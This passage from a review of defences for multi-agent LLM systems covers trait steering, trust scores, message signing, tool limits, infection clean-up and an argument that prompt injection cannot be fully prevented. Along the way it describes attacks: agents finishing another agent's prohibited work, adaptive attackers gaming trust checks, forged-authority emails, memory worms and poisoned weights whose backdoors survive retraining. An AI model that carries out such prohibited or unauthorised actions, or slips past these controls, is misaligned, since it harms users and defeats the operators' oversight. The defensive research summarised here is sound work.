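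An agent can also drift gradually, picking up other agents' habits over a long conversation. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) studied this in games where three agents talk and then choose whether to cooperate. One agent had a neutral prompt, one a benevolent prompt and one a malicious prompt. The neutral agent answered a questionnaire about its traits before and after each game.

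The defence reminds the agent of traits it already had. Before the game, the agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions on each of twelve traits. A trait is a core trait if at least 85% of the answers match it. Before each of the agent's turns, the system repeats the prompt and adds a statement that expresses a core trait, such as the importance of treating people kindly.

In Llama 3.3 70B, agreement with statements expressing agreeableness fell by 32 percentage points after games with a malicious player. It fell by 46 points when the system repeated only the prompt, and by 6 points when it added the trait statements. Across four models and ten traits, adding the trait statements worked better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 cases. In three of the four models, agents given the trait statements also won more often than those given only the prompt.

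The experiment may overstate how well the defence works, for two reasons. The repeated prompt described the agent as "a competitive game player", which could explain why repetition made it less cooperative. The reminders also came from the same set of statements as the questionnaire, so the agent may partly have been agreeing with what it had just read.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not be enough to make it resist other agents. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents another agent's half-finished unsafe work and told them to continue. In four model set-ups, the agents carried out prohibited actions in 40–95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. The rate was 5 to 45 percentage points lower when the agents received the same harmful request directly. Wu and colleagues proposed training agents to recognise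 and abandon such work, but did not test this.

### Adjusting how much agents trust one another

In the opinion model that Abedini and colleagues used, making agents more stubborn reduces the influence of every colleague, honest or not. Their trust rule tries to reduce only the attacker's influence:

1. The operator asks every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers.
2. Each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gives a score of 0.64 and 40% gives 0.16.
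3. During a discussion, the operator attaches the sender's score to each message.
4. The prompt tells the recipients to add up the scores behind each answer and follow the most trusted side instead of the simple majority.

This worked well against an attacker that always gave wrong answers, but an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly could exploit its high score afterwards. Abedini and colleagues therefore added spot checks. On a random 20% of later questions, the operator compares each agent's first answer with the correct one and adjusts the agent's score. The table shows the share of honest agents misled, averaged over three network positions and two sets of questions.

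| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Warm-up and spot checks, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against the adaptive attacker, warm-up scores alone were much worse than no defence. The agents probably did not do the sum in the fourth step. In a fully connected group of six, an attacker with a score of 1 faces four honest colleagues who would have a combined score of 2.56 if each had answered 80% of the questions correctly. The honest colleagues should outweigh the attacker, but the attacker misled 95% of the GPT-OSS agents, which suggests that the agents followed the colleague with the highest score. Calculating the totals in ordinary software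 might prevent this.

With spot checks, three of the five models still did worse than they had without trust scores. The comparison is harsh on the defence because it assumes that the attacker knows which questions are the warm-up. But if an attacker lies about only one kind of alert, which makes up 1% of cases, spot-checking 20% of cases will catch a lie about once in every 500 cases. The defence also requires a central operator who knows the right answers to a fifth of the questions. An operator of triage agents could learn those answers only by having people investigate the alerts.

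Another approach, used in *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), is to train a policy that decides which agents should exchange messages. When one of three agents deliberately gave wrong answers, accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points with this policy and by 8.57 to 10 points with older methods. These figures would fit a test of only 70 questions, in which case the policy led to two extra mistakes and the older methods to six or seven.

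### Checking messages and limiting tools

The defences so far depend on a model's judgement. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four controls that work outside the model, on a team of six agents that analyse financial documents:

- **Signing** adds a cryptographic signature to each message, with a record of the agents that contributed to it. Recipients set unsigned messages aside.
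- **Cleaning** checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and looks for text that resembles an instruction.
- **Tool limits** let each agent use only the tools its role requires.
- **Anomaly detection** flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded, depending on where the attack entered or what it targeted.

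| Control | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each control mainly protects one route, so using them together works much better than using any single one. Paul and Nandy report that the combination cut overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average of the first row of their table, but averaging the last row the same way gives 3.2%, not 4.2%, so there is probably an error. The reduction is large either way.

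The test was small, with one team of agents, three models from 2024 and 50 attack texts for each of 14 types of attack. The 1.2% for messages between agents is about two successes in 200 attempts. The attack texts were also fixed before the controls were in place, and Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to leading defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

The controls added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger drawback than the delay, because the cleaning filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a task, about 30% of tasks will contain at least one false alarm.

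Signing proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. If a triage agent reads a poisoned log and concludes that a login is harmless, it will sign its mistaken report with a valid key. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) makes this point about systems that reject every invalid proof, where a compromised signer can still make false claims that satisfy all the rules. So it is surprising that signing worked so well for Paul and Nandy, whose attacks included misled agents passing on instructions. The record of earlier contributors may have helped.

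Signatures reliably stop outsiders from posing as a trusted source. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that attack success across 37 models fell from 31.2% to 0.88% when a short notice replaced content that lacked a valid signature. The test covered over 41,000 responses but only 44 different prompts.

Tool limits can contain an agent that has already been fooled. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a team in which one agent checks requests and another carries them out. Attackers could mislead the checking agent with a forged approval, but an action also needed a task-specific signed token from a separate authorisation system. An added monitoring layer reduced false alarms about hijacked agents from 49% to 7%.

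Strict limits can also stop legitimate work. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found that barring agents from sending messages stopped a worm from spreading, and barring them from writing files stopped it from persisting, but only the most restrictive permissions did both. Those permissions also prevented the agents from doing their jobs. *AGATE* (2026) uses a more selective control, which tracks where data came from and blocks only actions that depend on untrusted sources. But it can lose track of text that an agent has translated or reworded, and it blocked at least one action in six of eleven harmless scenarios.

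These controls are all unlikely to detect a subliminal cue, which contains no instruction and may arrive in a properly signed message. Rewording every message might disrupt such cues, but it could also remove the caveats that mark a claim as unverified.

### Mixing models and limiting contact

Agents that run on different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps when one of three agents is hostile. The agents solved hard maths problems and revised their answers over five rounds. With two honest Llama 3.1 70B agents and a hostile one, at least one honest agent abandoned the right answer on 31% of the questions that both had initially answered correctly. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced one of the honest Llama agents, the rate fell to 6%. In a group of GPT-4.1 agents, the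 same replacement reduced it from 9.1% to 5.4%.

The replacement may have helped because it was better at maths, rather than because it was a different model. It was also one of the two honest agents whose answers counted, so part of the improvement could come from it being less likely to change its own correct answers. A fairer test would add a different model of equal ability and measure only the remaining Llama agent.

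A new agent from another company could also be hostile. In groups without any other attacker, the honest agents' final accuracy was 42% with three Llama agents, 71% when an honest GPT-OSS agent replaced one of them, and 22% when the GPT-OSS agent was hostile. At those rates, adding an agent of unknown loyalty improves expected accuracy as long as the chance that it is hostile is below 59%:

(71 − 42) / (71 − 22) ≈ 0.59

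An operator who wants to avoid the worst outcome might still decline at a much lower risk.

Hubs need more protection than other agents. The coordinating agent was a target in eight of Paul and Nandy's 14 types of attack. In Abedini's experiments, an attacker at the hub misled twice as many agents as an attacker in a fully connected network. An operator could put the strongest model and the strictest checks at the hub, or divide the role among several agents. But removing the hub would greatly increase the number of links, since twenty agents need 19 links through a hub and 190 if they all talk to one another.

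Limits on forwarding reduce the reproduction number R directly. In the earlier example of an infected triage agent that hands over four cases a day, R was 1.5 if half of the convinced readers saved the payload. Allowing only two handovers a day reduces R to 0.75, so the outbreak dies out, but it also halves the number of legitimate handovers. In Microsoft's relay test, limits on the agents' actions finally stopped the message.

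Operators must also close channels they created by accident. Wu and colleagues found that a common tool for running coding agents put supposedly separate agents on the same internal network, where one could read a file from another. Disconnecting the receiving agent from the network blocked this without stopping its local work. Isolation can also stop a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that sandboxing, which restricts what an agent's programs can reach, broke the infection loop of the worm in *AgentWorm* in tests.

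### Cleaning up an infection

Removing the original attacker leaves behind the agents it has already misled. INFA-Guard, a defence by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), replaces suspected attackers with copies of the agent that looks least suspicious, and has a language model correct the replies of agents that seem to have been misled. In teams of GPT-4o mini agents, it reduced the success rate of memory attacks after three rounds from 38.3% to 6.1%, while G-Safeguard, which only isolates suspected attackers, reduced it to 18.0%. For attacks through tools, the rates were 67.5% without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard.

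The replacement copies the trusted agent's role, memory and tools as well as its model. This could be a problem in a team of specialists, because a copy of the agent that searches logs cannot take over from the agent that contacts customers.

Differences between agents can make infected ones easier to find. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) tested a detector on 800 agents, 70% of which held images designed to spread an attack. At best, the detector found all the infected agents, and it wrongly flagged at most 17 of the 240 clean ones (about 7%). When it could not compare responses from different personas, it found only 23% of the infected agents.

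Cleaning has to be fast to stop a very contagious payload. The projections in *AgentWorm* imply that operators would have to clean between two thirds and four fifths of the infected agents in every cycle to push R below 1. Cleaning also has to be thorough. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening or summarising an agent's memory did not reliably remove malicious instructions. Deleting the whole memory is safer, but the agent loses everything useful it has learned.

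Even removing every attacker may not restore a group's earlier behaviour. Magistrali and Shani's triage agents largely recovered after honest agents replaced the attackers, but De Marzo's groups could remain locked into the attacker's opinion.

Several other remedies are still proposals. *Zombie Agents* recommends storing untrusted data separately from instructions and recording the source of every memory. Operators could also quarantine infected agents and restore their stored data from clean backups, as they do with worm-infected computers. But a backup helps only if it predates the infection, which is hard to confirm when a payload has looked like an ordinary note for weeks.

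### An argument that prevention can never be complete

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every injection without also blocking legitimate requests. Many defences look for instructions hidden in data, but an email might contain only a claim that the head of department has approved a refund. The agent should pay if the claim is true, but an attacker could send the same email to get a refund that nobody approved.

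If the agent cannot check the claim and sees the same thing whether the request is legitimate or an attack, it must pay with the same probability p in both cases. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Making the agent more cautious lowers the first rate and raises the second by the same amount.

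In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments on false context, a model repeatedly rewrote emails to get an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply that its user had not authorised. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common successful tactic was to invent an earlier message from the user. The same emails worked on three other models 63–93% of the time. Two injection-detection filters could barely distinguish emails that falsely claimed authority from those that did not, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59.

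The proof applies only when the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what it can verify. If a triage agent is told that the backup service may log in at night, it can look up the service's permissions. Checking signatures, consulting official records and asking the user make ambiguous cases rarer, but each takes time and covers only some claims. Clear limits from the user also help. When an email combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden one in 65% of cases. The rate fell to 12% after the user stated that outside messages needed approval.

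Another defence is to block dangerous actions in situations that do not call for them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tests a system that withholds risky tools unless a record shows that the agent has authorisation. No injection succeeded when the record was genuine, whatever its wording, but 25% succeeded when attackers could forge the record. The system also refuses legitimate actions that lack a record. However, it bases the decision on a record, which is easier to protect than a model that injected text can manipulate.

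Prevention also does not have to be perfect to stop an outbreak in a population. Suppose an infected agent contacts twenty others and every successful injection creates a new carrier. R is then 6.2 at the 31% success rate that Paul and Nandy measured for messages between agents. With signing, they measured a 2.8% success rate, which lowers R to 0.56, so the outbreak dies out. A low R offers little protection if one successful injection can do serious damage, or if the attacker does not rely on spread.

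### When the bias is in the shared weights

Most of these defences assume that some agents are sound, so they fail if all the agents run on the same poisoned model. Every biased agent signs its messages correctly and uses only permitted tools. Trust scores fall equally for all agents, which leaves their relative influence unchanged. Resetting an agent's memory does not change its weights, and a replacement copied from another agent has the same bias. Steering by implicit traits could reinforce the bias if the bias shows up as one of the model's core traits. Robust averaging works only during training and can miss small changes.

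Adding other models to a population helps if they do not share the bias, but models from different companies can react alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulates a stock market in which agents read a fake headline. When the agents used a mixture of three models, the market crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400, because all three models tended to sell.

Limits outside the model worked better. A simple rule that froze orders after a sharp price movement reduced the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%, whichever model the agents used. With 400 agents, it also caused between 0.6 and 2.4 unnecessary halts per calm hour on the two models that traded in calm conditions. But a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 disturbances, because each sale triggered others.

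Such limits are less useful against a small, steady bias. Suppose twenty triage agents together make 40 decisions a day about backup logins, and a rule pauses closures after more than six in a day. If the decisions are independent and the agents close 5% of these logins, the rule triggers about once every ten months. If a poisoned model raises the rate to 8%, the rule triggers about once a month, and the agents still make most of the extra closures.

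Finding that kind of bias requires an outside standard, such as human review of a random sample of decisions. The company can then replace or retrain the model. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, retraining on clean data removed most of the planted preferences, but backdoors often survived, so reverting to a version from before the poisoning is safer if the company still has one.
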